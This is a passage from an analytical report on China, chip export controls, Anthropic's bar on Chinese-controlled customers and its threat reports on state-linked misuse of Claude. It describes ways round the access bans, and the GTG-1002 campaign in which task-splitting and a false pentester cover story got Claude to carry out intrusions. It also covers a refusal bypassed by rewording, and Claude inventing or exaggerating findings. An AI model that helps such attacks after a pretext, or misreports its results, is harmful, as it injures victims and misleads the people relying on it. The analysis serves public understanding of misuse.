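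*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that American policy raised the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China, but that Chinese developers learned to innovate with permitted chips, more efficient models and better software. DeepSeek's work on the H800 is an example.

Anthropic replies that Beijing started its main industrial plan and its national chip fund years before the controls. China's response to looser rules supports this. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) concludes that the decision to sell H200s to China doesn't appear to have changed the country's drive to make its own chips. Chinese regulators also stopped imports of the H20 after Washington allowed them again, apparently to help domestic suppliers. If Beijing turns away American chips when it can buy them, selling more is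 unlikely to keep China dependent on Nvidia.

This answers the argument for selling now better than it answers the charge that the controls helped Huawei. Beijing wanted to make its own chips before 2022, but Huawei lacked customers. Epoch AI examined 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that more than 90% had been trained on Western hardware. The controls gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to move to Huawei, and now that they have rewritten their software, they have less reason to move back. The controls probably did speed up Chinese chipmaking, though nobody has measured by how much.

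It matters to Anthropic whether the push is strong enough to close the gap before powerful AI arrives. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in the supply of usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink rapidly, from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from almost 3 times to 9 times over the same period, because SMIC cannot buy the machines that print the finest circuits. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking circuits, but its first AI chip of this kind is not due until 2030. On this forecast, the controls hold until the end of the decade, which is much less reassuring if powerful AI does not arrive until the late 2030s.

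### What Chinese executives say

The most persuasive evidence for Anthropic's view comes from Chinese companies. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in its December 2025 paper on V3.2. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the fear that imports would slow China's move to its own chips. Anthropic adds that the Chinese who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media, who probably hope to influence American policy.

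It is reasonable to believe that Chinese AI executives are short of chips, because their complaints fit the memory figures and the size of the smuggling trade. They do have reasons to exaggerate, since they want American chips and can use a shortage to excuse a weaker model.

The controls may not be the only thing holding back Chinese AI. The analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese laboratories, particularly startups, lack both chips and capital. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Anthropic also says that Chinese laboratories lack the revenue and capital to compete. McGuire, however, thinks Chinese cloud companies spend little mainly because they can't buy the chips. Both explanations may be true, but if capital is a separate limit, some of America's lead would remain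 without any controls, and the controls deserve less credit for it.

### What would settle the dispute?

Both sides expect another good Chinese model, so its release would not settle the question. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres is a better test. If Chinese laboratories depend on rented American chips, their models should start to fall further behind as the laboratories lose access, though perhaps not for many months, because they must first train new models. But in the rough calculation above, losing every rented chip adds only two months to the lag of a laboratory with the latest methods. The British institute's range is three months wide, so its measurements could easily miss an effect of that size.

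Knowing which chips trained which models would be more revealing. If independent researchers confirmed that a Chinese laboratory had trained a model from random weights entirely on Chinese chips, and the model was within a few months of the American frontier, that would seriously undermine Anthropic's explanation, unless distillation had supplied much of the model's ability. In a statement to The Wire China, Nvidia pointed to Chinese models "optimized to perform on domestic hardware", but running a model well on Huawei's chips is much easier than training it on them.

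The customer records that the November rule requires could instead support Anthropic's position. If the Commerce Department published totals from them, outsiders could see whether the labs with the best models were also the largest renters, and whether those labs fell behind after losing access.

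## Who is barred from using Claude, and how is the bar enforced?

A Chinese company that cannot train a frontier model can still pay to use one. Anthropic chose to bar Chinese-controlled customers from using Claude, though no American law required it to, and has spent much of 2026 trying to enforce the ban.

### From location to ownership

Anthropic has never offered Claude in mainland China. It opened the chatbot to the public in the United States and Britain in July 2023, then added many other countries, according to *Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude account bans on the Chinese technology site TMTPost. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that companies in Russia, Iran and North Korea could not use it either.

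Until September 2025, a company in Beijing could not open a Claude account, but its subsidiary in Singapore could. The Decoder cites a *Financial Times* report that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were helping their owners evade controls and acquire American technology. Anthropic said such subsidiaries were still using Claude, and it changed its terms to bar them.

The new terms bar any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a place where Anthropic does not offer Claude. A stake of more than 50% is enough, but a smaller one might be too. For example, if a Chinese shareholder held 40% of a company and appointed most of its board, Anthropic could still refuse the company. Anthropic did not explain how it would judge such cases.

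Indirect ownership is easiest to follow in an example. Suppose a firm in Singapore makes accounting software. A holding company in Luxembourg owns 60% of the firm, and a technology group in Shenzhen owns 80% of the holding company. No Chinese company appears among the Singapore firm's own shareholders. There are two ways to work out the Shenzhen group's share:

- Follow control down the chain. The group has a majority of the holding company, which has a majority of the firm, so the firm counts as majority-owned and Anthropic bars it.
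- Multiply the stakes. 80% of 60% is 48%, so the firm passes the 50% test.

The US Treasury follows the chain of ownership when it applies its sanctions. Anthropic did not name a method in its announcement, but the Singapore firm would probably be barred either way, because the Shenzhen group controls it. If the group cut its stake in the holding company to 45%, it would no longer own a majority, and Anthropic would have to find out who actually ran the holding company.

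The 50% test depends on where the owning company has its headquarters, not on its shareholders' nationality. ByteDance has said that global investors own about 60% of it, but its headquarters are in Beijing, so the rule covers its subsidiaries everywhere. A California company wholly owned by a Chinese citizen living there would not fall under the test.

### Does Chinese law support Anthropic's reasons?

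Besides the legal pressure on Chinese companies and the risk of distillation, Anthropic said it made the change because such companies could use Claude to build products that end up serving the Chinese military.

The claim about the law is largely right. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Article 35 of the 2021 Data Security Law also requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security services collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes.

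The laws require intelligence agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights, and the 2017 law is unclear about whether it applies to a subsidiary abroad. Huawei's lawyers have told American regulators that it does not. But if the law binds the parent company, the parent can order the subsidiary to comply. A company that wanted to refuse would also have to rely on courts that answer to the Communist Party.

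It is less clear what the Chinese state would gain. A customer has its own requests, Claude's answers, the software it has built with them, and the account, but never Claude's weights. Most of this would be of little use to an intelligence service. The account might be more useful, since officers could work through a real company's subscription without attracting attention, but they could also buy access from a reseller. Anthropic's announcement gave no example of a Chinese-owned customer that had passed anything to the state.

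The distillation argument depends less on Chinese law. Any company with an account can copy a model's answers, but a Chinese laboratory has a strong commercial motive to do so. An ownership rule blocks the easiest way to copy them, though it does little against the false accounts that Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have used. The worry about competition with American companies is also partly commercial, since Anthropic is one of those companies.

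### What the rule cost

An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" and conceded that some business would go to competitors. The newspaper named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies that could be affected. Anthropic's revenue was $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025, or about $3.3 billion a year. If the executive meant $100 million to $300 million a year, the rule put roughly 3% to 9% of revenue at risk.

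Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked in China for 15 years, expected a modest effect. He told AFP that American providers already faced barriers in China and that the affected groups had been choosing Chinese AI anyway. If most of them had already left, Anthropic would have had little to lose. But the larger estimate deserves more weight because the executive could see the company's accounts, even if that estimate also makes the sacrifice look impressive.

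Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, responded within hours by releasing tools to help Claude customers switch to its GLM-4.5 model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. It offered 20 million free tokens and a much lower price than Claude's. Alibaba had made a similar offer in 2024, when OpenAI restricted access for developers in China. This is awkward for Anthropic, because the customers it turns away can help fund the Chinese models it wants to keep from catching up.

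### Identity checks

At first, Anthropic had few public means of enforcing the rule. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude* (2026) called this a first for a major consumer chatbot. Many users objected to the loss of privacy, and some said they would cancel their subscriptions.

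Anthropic verifies the identity of only some users. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, a user may be asked to verify when trying to use certain features, during routine checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. An outside company, Persona, handles the check and stores the images it collects. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who the user is.

Anthropic's rules concern where people live and who owns their company, but a passport shows neither. This may explain some of the confusion in October 2026, when users complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and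 Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not confirmed nationality was the reason.

Holders of Chinese passports had mixed results with account checks. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), one user describes passing a check on 31 October, then losing the account after another on 12 November. Others kept using Claude after showing a Chinese passport. Updated terms that took effect on 12 November again tied access to location and ownership. The US government's June 2026 order, a separate measure, did concern foreign nationals.

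These are individual complaints, and users who pass a check have little reason to post about it. By 12 November, Anthropic had not published how many checks it had run or accounts it had closed, so nobody outside the company can say how often it blocks the wrong person. Some blocks are certainly mistakes. TMTPost reports that a subscriber lost an account in January 2025, opened another with the same payment card and lost that one within a minute. Anthropic then restored the first account and apologised.

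Anthropic also recently blocked people who were visiting mainland China or Hong Kong, according to Gestión's *Anthropic excluye a inversionistas de China y Hong Kong*. The block makes sense if the aim is to keep Claude out of those places, but a visiting American engineer poses none of the risks that Anthropic cited in 2025.

### Subsidiaries, cloud platforms and resellers

Customers can also use Claude through cloud companies that host it, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The ownership rule covers these customers too, but as of September 2025 Anthropic had not said how it would enforce the rule there.

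In early July 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies were still getting in. The Russian news site The Insider, in *FT*, summarised its findings:

- Staff at Ant, the Chinese financial technology group, used corporate Claude accounts through an internal network connected to its Singapore subsidiary.
- ByteDance did not provide Claude itself, but from 2026 it let engineers claim back the cost of personal subscriptions.
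- Some companies bought access through Microsoft's Azure cloud for entities registered in Singapore, and staff in mainland China then used it over internal networks.

The newspaper relied on people familiar with the arrangements, who said these broke Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese law. If the account of Ant is accurate, a Chinese group was still using Claude through a Singapore subsidiary ten months after Anthropic changed its terms to prevent this.

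Anthropic replied that it was the only major AI developer to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including their subsidiaries abroad. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, the company said it was improving its detection systems and closing accounts that broke the rules worldwide. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) also described a stronger effort to detect indirect access. Anthropic had already used its programming tool, Claude Code, to look for users in China, partly by checking the time zone on their devices.

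Individual users in China mostly reach Claude through resellers. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a large grey market of "transfer stations", which pass users' requests to Claude, sometimes for as little as 10% of the official price. Their customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that Anthropic and the White House misread this market when they treat it mainly as a tool of Chinese AI laboratories.

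She also finds that each new barrier has led to a new workaround. After the identity checks began, sellers advertised accounts that had already passed them. This harms people who have never used Claude, because some dealers get through the checks with biometric data collected from others, often the poor. The resellers may also sell records of their customers' conversations, which could be used for fraud or to train models. Stricter checks may raise the price of access for ordinary users while giving criminals more business.

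Some resellers set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon, according to DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*. An ownership rule is weak against these companies because their registered owners might not be Chinese, and Anthropic would have to discover that the companies had no real business of their own.

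### How many people in China still use Claude?

There is no reliable public count of Claude users in China, but indirect evidence suggests that use is widespread. DT Next, citing a South Korean newspaper, reports that tens of thousands of businesses across China resell access to AI, including six of the 30 companies in one Beijing office building. Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in the world in April 2026, and Qian hints that hidden Chinese users are part of the reason. But Singapore also has many international companies and programmers, so the ranking cannot show how many of its users are really in China.

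Customers that Anthropic found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, according to its share prospectus, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). TMTPost assumes that users in China account for a considerable part of that revenue, but the figure covers every country and every kind of violation.

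A breakdown by country would show how much Anthropic earns from a market it does not officially serve, but not how many people use Claude there, since one reseller account can serve many customers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that stricter enforcement could reduce revenue, so it has a financial reason to enforce its rule slowly, despite its policy reason to act quickly.

TMTPost also noticed that Claude had added a Simplified Chinese interface, "China" as a billing region, and payment through UnionPay, China's main bank card network. Some Chinese users joked that Anthropic was luring them in to ban them. The language and the card are useful to many people who live where Claude is available, so the changes don't show that Anthropic was planning to enter the Chinese market.

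### Reactions in Beijing and inside Anthropic

China's government also blocks Claude. Qian thinks the government is not especially motivated to stop Chinese developers from using advanced American models. This makes sense, since the developers gain better tools and Beijing takes on little risk. Zhou (2026) notes in *The China Clause* that Anthropic told investors China might respond to American restrictions by limiting access to American models.

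Yao Shunyu, a physicist who had joined Anthropic in October 2024 and worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, left for Google DeepMind soon after the September 2025 announcement. 51.ca's *强烈反对”公司反华言论,姚顺宇宣布跳槽* reproduces his explanation. He wrote that about 40% of his reason for leaving was strong disagreement with Anthropic's "anti-china statements", especially the announcement's phrase "adversarial nations like China". He believed that most people at the company would disagree with the phrase too, but saw no way for him to stay.

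Yao did not leave only because of China, and his view of his colleagues was an impression. He still recommended Anthropic to physicists who wanted to start in AI. But his complaint points to a real inconsistency. Anthropic usually says that its quarrel is with the Communist Party, not the Chinese people, yet here it called the whole country an adversary. It could have made the same argument about Chinese law without that phrase. American laboratories employ many researchers from China, and Amodei had said he hoped DeepSeek's engineers would come to work in the United States.

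### Is ownership a good test of risk?

Ownership is a fairly good guide to who can give a company orders, which is what Anthropic's legal argument depends on, but a much weaker guide to what the company does with Claude. For example, the rule bars a Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore that wants help with customer service, but does not automatically bar a European firm that sells drones and is 45% Chinese-owned.

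Amodei once seemed to favour restricting AI according to how it is used. According to TMTPost, he said in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk that American companies could offer AI services to China for work such as drug discovery and energy while restricting military uses. The ownership rule makes no exception for such work, so a Chinese-owned drug company cannot use Claude even in a laboratory abroad.

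A test based on use would be fairer but harder to apply. Code for managing a warehouse looks much the same whether the warehouse holds medicine or ammunition, and a customer can lie about what the code is for. Anthropic can check ownership in company registers before it sells anything, but this works best on large companies with public records and lawyers who read the terms, and worst on companies willing to hide behind a shell company.

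Anthropic may not always get to decide whether to serve customers linked to China. It warns in its prospectus that the US government could restrict AI companies from doing so. Such a law would also apply to OpenAI and Google, so customers Anthropic refused could no longer simply switch to another American developer.

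## What do Anthropic's threat reports show about state-linked users?

Some of the people who get past Anthropic's barriers work for governments. The company's main threat reports cover March, August and November 2025 and the period from December 2025 to August 2026. They describe 22 cases that Anthropic links to a state, some firmly and some loosely. Ten involve China, four Russia, four Iran, two North Korea, one Mali and one the United Arab Emirates. This count excludes the distillation campaigns by Chinese AI laboratories. The Chinese cases are the hardest for outsiders to check.

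### How Anthropic makes a threat report

Anthropic finds most cases through its own monitoring. Programs called classifiers scan the use of Claude for signs of forbidden activity, and investigators also search for suspicious patterns. Some cases begin with outside leads. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one that began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner, and another that began with a tip from OpenAI.

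The company then bans the accounts and looks for others connected to them, for example through a shared server. A ban doesn't always keep a user out. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to American models, and the operator was back within days.

To decide who was responsible, investigators draw on several kinds of evidence:

- What users reveal about themselves. Iranian propagandists hid behind foreign phone numbers but named their institutions and job titles in their conversations with Claude.
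- Technical traces. North Korean hackers tried to open accounts from internet addresses that Google and the security company Silent Push had already linked to them.
- Language and aims. Anthropic connected one hacker to China partly because he or she wrote in Chinese and chose targets that suited Chinese interests.
- Outside reporting, such as a journalist's investigation of the same organisation.

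Anthropic sometimes states its level of confidence in a conclusion. In American intelligence work, "high confidence" means that a judgement rests on good information from several sources, though it may still be wrong. In many cases Anthropic gives no level and uses only phrases such as "we believe" or "consistent with".

Anthropic chooses which cases to publish. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) quotes the company as saying it picked the March 2025 cases because they clearly illustrated emerging trends. In 2026, Anthropic described its cases as the most notable and novel it had found. The reports are therefore poor evidence of how common each kind of misuse is.

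Outsiders can sometimes check how text from Claude was used. A post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, matched word for word text that Anthropic had found in a user's account. But they cannot see the accounts or the full conversations, and Anthropic rarely names the victims. The sample prompts in the August 2025 report are simulations that Anthropic's staff wrote.

### Fake personas, fake programmers and Vietnamese networks

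Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the first of the reports, came out on 23 April 2025 and attributed none of the activity it described to a government. Its main case was a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 social media bots, according to the AI Incident Database (2025). Claude also decided when the bots should comment on or share real people's posts. According to Candid.Technology, the activity resembled a state campaign, but Anthropic found no link to a state.

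Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes three state-linked cases, two of them North Korean. In the larger of those two, North Koreans used Claude to invent professional histories, pass interviews and do remote programming jobs at technology companies. Their wages help pay for North Korea's weapons programmes, and the FBI puts the income from such schemes at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Anthropic reported "a large number" of accounts but gave no figure. It found that about 80% of the use was consistent with holding down a job.

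The fraud is well documented, and Anthropic (2025) acknowledges that it predates language models and that the FBI had already reported it. Anthropic's new claim is that these workers cannot write basic code or a professional email without Claude. Their questions suggest this, but Anthropic sees only their requests for help, and a competent programmer who hands routine work to Claude would make some of the same requests. If the claim is right, North Korea no longer needs to train each worker for years and could place many more of them.

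In the other North Korean case, hackers who infect software developers' computers through fake job interviews created four accounts in October 2024 but never used Claude. Anthropic's systems banned two of the accounts immediately, and the hackers abandoned the others without sending a prompt.

In the August report's Chinese case, a hacker spent nine months attacking Vietnamese infrastructure. Claude wrote scanning tools, analysed the results, gave advice, and helped with 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what hackers do. Anthropic wrote that the hacker "appears to have compromised" major telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural systems, but did not say how many. It called the hacker's methods consistent with those of Chinese state hacking groups, which is weaker than saying that the state was responsible.

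### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation by a "Chinese state-sponsored group." Anthropic named the group GTG-1002, using its label for people who abuse AI, Generative Threat Group. The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the campaign, banning accounts as it found them, and confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

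The operators built a system around Claude Code that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for genuine cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. The attacks then went through these steps:

1. A person chose the targets.
2. Claude mapped each target's systems and looked for weaknesses, working on several targets at once.
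3. Claude wrote code to exploit a weakness, tested it and reported back. A person decided whether to go ahead.
4. Claude broke in, collected passwords and worked out which systems they opened. People approved access to the most sensitive ones.
5. Claude copied data and sorted it by its value as intelligence. A person made the final choice of what to take.
6. Claude wrote up the whole operation, so that another operator could continue it. Anthropic saw signs that the group passed its access on to other teams.

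Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on extracting a database and the human spent five to twenty minutes. The group mostly used ordinary open-source security tools and built its own software to connect them to Claude.

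Claude also often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### How much did Claude do on its own?

Critics in the security industry doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. The figure of 80% to 90% is hard to interpret because it depends on which work counts. In Anthropic's two examples, people account for 1% to 14% of the time. But the examples begin after someone has built the attack system, and Anthropic can see only what happens inside Claude. As a hypothetical, if building the system took two people a month, or about 320 hours, and Claude then worked for ten hours on each of 30 targets, people would have done about half the work. Claude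 could therefore have done nearly all of the work during an intrusion but far less of the whole campaign.

Anthropic based its estimate partly on speed, arguing that no person could have sent requests so fast. It first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. That pace rules out someone typing each request, but ordinary software can send several requests a second without making any decisions. Claude also worked out which passwords opened which systems and sorted the stolen data, which is better evidence of autonomy because those tasks require judgement.

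Claude's false claims also don't fit well with the small human role. If people had to check everything Claude reported, a few minutes of review per attack seems too little, unless they checked it elsewhere or accepted some failures. Unreliable work by Claude may have caused some of the campaign's failures.

Later cases make the basic account more believable. By September 2026 Anthropic had found criminals, a lone political hacker and Russian spies using similar systems, and anyone could download attack software that worked in much the same way. This evidence also comes from Anthropic, but other investigators know some of the groups well.

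### Who was behind it?

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", as SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reported. But the full account does not explain the basis for this attribution. It describes the operation as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and the targets as the kind an intelligence service would want. Anthropic may have had network addresses or other evidence that it chose not to publish.

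Resources and coordination have become weaker evidence since then. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic writes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation, because AI gives lone hackers abilities that once required a government. It also attributes the campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group. That may only be a change of wording, but it describes the public evidence more fairly.

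Security companies usually publish technical indicators with such a report, including the internet addresses and domains that hackers used and digital fingerprints of their files. Other organisations can search their own systems for these to see whether the same group attacked them. Anthropic published none for GTG-1002. The group's reliance on common tools explains the lack of file fingerprints, but not the lack of addresses. Anthropic said it had notified the authorities and industry partners, and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. Some specialists may have seen the evidence, but Anthropic cited no government or security company that had confirmed it.

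China's foreign ministry responded to the accusation with its usual statement that China opposes hacking and acts against it under the law. The denial is weak evidence, since Beijing would probably say the same whether or not it was involved.

Others objected that the story suited Anthropic. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source AI out of existence. The account does end with a commercial message. Anthropic argues that it should keep releasing models that can do such things because defenders need the same abilities, and says its own investigators used Claude extensively on the case. But it also had to admit that hackers had fooled its safeguards with a simple cover story and used its product to break into real organisations, and it probably would not have invented a story that unflattering.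 Its commercial motive is a better reason to doubt the emphasis on autonomy than to doubt that the attacks took place.

### Chinese cases in the September 2026 report

Anthropic published a report on misuse on 10 September 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) called it the company's most detailed account of misuse so far. Eight of the report's cases involve users whom Anthropic connects to the Chinese state, or whose work served the state's priorities. None of them used a Mythos model.

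| Aim | Scale | Claude's role | Who Anthropic thinks it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking and research into software flaws | About 50 organisations | Scanned networks, looked for flaws, collected documents | Chinese speakers probably based in Changsha, two of them undergraduates |
| Recruiting informants with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria | More than 100 WhatsApp groups monitored | Profiled people, wrote and translated messages in Syrian Arabic | Government-aligned; low confidence that it was a contractor and not a state body itself |
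| Files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | Four parallel streams of work | Translated sources and wrote dossiers | Believed to be a government-aligned intelligence operation |
| Watching petitioners and dissidents | Three linked operations; one named 10 citizens for "control" | Ran monitoring software and wrote daily briefings | Linked to city police and state security bodies |
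| Monitoring public opinion | 15 to 30 or more articles a day | Rated articles for political sensitivity and reworded them | Medium confidence: a contractor with government clients |
| An anti-torpedo weapon | A proposal of more than 200 pages | Drafted documents and wrote parts of the control software | Associated with a defence manufacturer, which it could not identify |
| Software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences | 12 targets in Taiwan in the default scenario | Built about 16 software modules | A defence researcher linked to institutions including a Chinese military academy |
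| Intelligence on microwave weapons | A three-person team | Researched suppliers and drafted briefings for senior officials | A defence intelligence writer with "state-grade" methods |

The first case is the hardest to classify. Anthropic calls it a "sustained espionage operation", and the group did study foreign governments and gather American military documents. But Anthropic also writes that the operators confined their hands-on break-ins to victims inside China, which is unexpected for a foreign intelligence service. One member, a student, had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking at another. The members could have been contractors, or ambitious students building a portfolio. CyberScoop (2026) described the group as "an exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates". If the group was not working for the state, China's total falls from ten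 to nine.

The surveillance cases support Amodei's fear that AI will let governments repress people with fewer human helpers. In the operation against religious groups, one person did work that would normally take a team of analysts. A local state security bureau wrote a manual on using Claude, which included a prompt telling it to act as an intelligence analyst for the state. The same bureau asked for the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. In the Syrian case, someone who spoke no Arabic kept up a recruitment effort for several days, with Claude translating the replies and judging whether the messages would convince their targets. The user looked for people whose relatives still lived in Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities could threaten them.

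Anthropic goes further than its evidence in one place, where it writes that the religious affairs unit had once consisted of many teams of analysts and now produced thousands of investigations a month from a single office. Its detailed account of the case describes one operator and four streams of work, but doesn't explain how Anthropic knows the unit's previous size.

Claude refused some requests, but not reliably. It declined to help with covert interrogation or creating fake identities on a large scale. In one of the police operations, it refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party's term for suppressing unrest. The user rephrased the request, and Claude gave guidance that named 10 private citizens to intercept, summon for questioning or watch closely. In another case, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

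China's security services did all this with an American model, although Chinese companies offer capable ones. They may have found Claude better or easier to use. Either way, the reports show that American leadership alone doesn't stop a repressive government from using the leading model if its officials can get an account. A ban also has limited effect on users who have alternatives. The person who built the radar-jamming software, for example, had already connected it to a model running on a private network.

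### Russia, Iran and the others

The other ten state-linked cases in the September report come from four countries.

| Country | Aim | Scale | Claude's role | Who Anthropic thinks it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Spying on Ukraine and its supporters | More than 20 organisations | Ran phishing, rebuilt malware, sorted stolen data | Consistent with public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard |
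| Russia | Propaganda in the Central African Republic | Daily radio broadcasts | Wrote scripts, staff contracts and forged documents | A coordinator for Politology, an influence group under Russian foreign intelligence |
| Russia | Articles and scripts for state media | Four accounts | Translated, rewrote and edited | High confidence that the work went to state media |
| Russia | Buying goods despite European trade controls | Five streams of work | Found suppliers and drafted orders that hid the buyer | An employee of a Moscow design bureau |
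| Iran | Propaganda at home and abroad | Three operations | Wrote plans, manuals and posts | Three named state institutions |
| Iran | Surveillance of Iranians | 16 accounts; one unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year | Built tools, including a malicious browser extension | High confidence: paramilitary and domestic security bodies |
| Iran | Profiling Israelis and Jewish organisations abroad | Hundreds of people | Built a profiling tool and helped disguise malware | "Iran-nexus" |
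| Iran | Tracking American warships | US naval forces in the region | Compiled targeting handbooks from public sources | "Iran-nexus", also building software for state systems |
| UAE | Discrediting the Muslim Brotherhood and UN critics | About 300 fake accounts | Wrote UN testimony for others to deliver and built files on politicians | High confidence: government officials |
| Mali | Intercepting phone traffic | About 25 million SIM cards | Designed and wrote the software | A consultant probably working with state intelligence |

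The first Russian case is the most serious break-in by a state in the report. The group copied mail from at least eight organisations, stole a drone maker's software and took over the WhatsApp accounts of former senior Ukrainian officials. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. It broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach the guests. It used AI to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until they no longer detected it. Anthropic traced the activity to a group that the American and British governments say is part of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft had independently described the hotel technique in July 2026.

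Outside evidence also supports the case in the Central African Republic, where All Eyes on Wagner identified the people involved. In one of the Iranian propaganda cases, public sources confirmed the roles of the men in charge. But Anthropic cites no independent confirmation for any of the eight Chinese cases, partly because propaganda has to appear in public and a secret file on a Tibetan monk does not. The lack of confirmation is therefore not a sign that Anthropic got those cases wrong, but readers have to take the company's word for much of what it reports about China, the country on which it most wants governments to act.

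Some of the cases complicate Anthropic's contrast between democracies and autocracies. Officials from the UAE, an American partner, used Claude to write testimony that Sudanese speakers were to deliver at the UN as independent witnesses. The report also covers private French and Turkish companies that ran networks of fake accounts, and an apparently Israeli-Singaporean company that built tools to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. Anthropic has not limited its reports to America's rivals, which is a point in the reports' favour.

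Not every weapons case was linked to a state. Anthropic judged that the Russians who used Claude to develop a swarm of attack drones were freelancers. It also found a group in northern Yemen designing missile guidance software, but did not say whom they worked for. The group tested a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

### How large is China's share?

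The 45% figure (ten of 22 cases) is a share of the cases Anthropic chose to publish. A three-person research team and a campaign against 30 organisations each count as one case. Anthropic's investigators will also find more Chinese users if they look harder for them, as they might after a year of public warnings about China.

China accounts for four of the seven surveillance cases with full write-ups and three of the six weapons cases, but none of the nine influence operations. OpenAI has repeatedly caught Chinese influence operations using ChatGPT, so their absence from Anthropic's reports doesn't mean that China avoids such work. Each company sees only its own users, so its reports partly reflect which groups prefer its product.

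The count also leaves out ordinary use. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research projects. Most were normal civilian science, and only some could also have had harmful uses. These users were still breaking Anthropic's rules on where it offers Claude.

### What other companies have found

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly named five state-linked groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea, that had used language models to do research, translate and fix code. Microsoft had not seen any especially new kinds of attack. In January 2025, Google reported that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini models among government-backed hackers, and that AI made hackers more productive but had not yet given them new abilities. OpenAI has also banned accounts that appeared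 to belong to the North Korean job scheme.

These reports confirm that the four countries' hackers use American AI, and Google's suggests that Chinese hackers are not always the heaviest users. They don't confirm the AI autonomy that Anthropic described in the GTG-1002 campaign of September 2025. Timing could explain the difference, since the Google and Microsoft findings came before tools like Claude Code were widely available, and hackers would naturally use a programming tool differently from a chatbot. Anthropic is still the only company to have published first-hand evidence of the GTG-1002 campaign.

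## What is the evidence of distillation and espionage against Anthropic?

Anthropic accuses several Chinese AI laboratories of training their models on Claude's answers. American intelligence and security agencies agree, and there is good reason to think the copying happened on a large scale. It is much less clear how much it helped the laboratories. The public has seen warnings about spies stealing Anthropic's secrets or Claude's weights, but very little evidence of it.

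### The disclosure of February 2026

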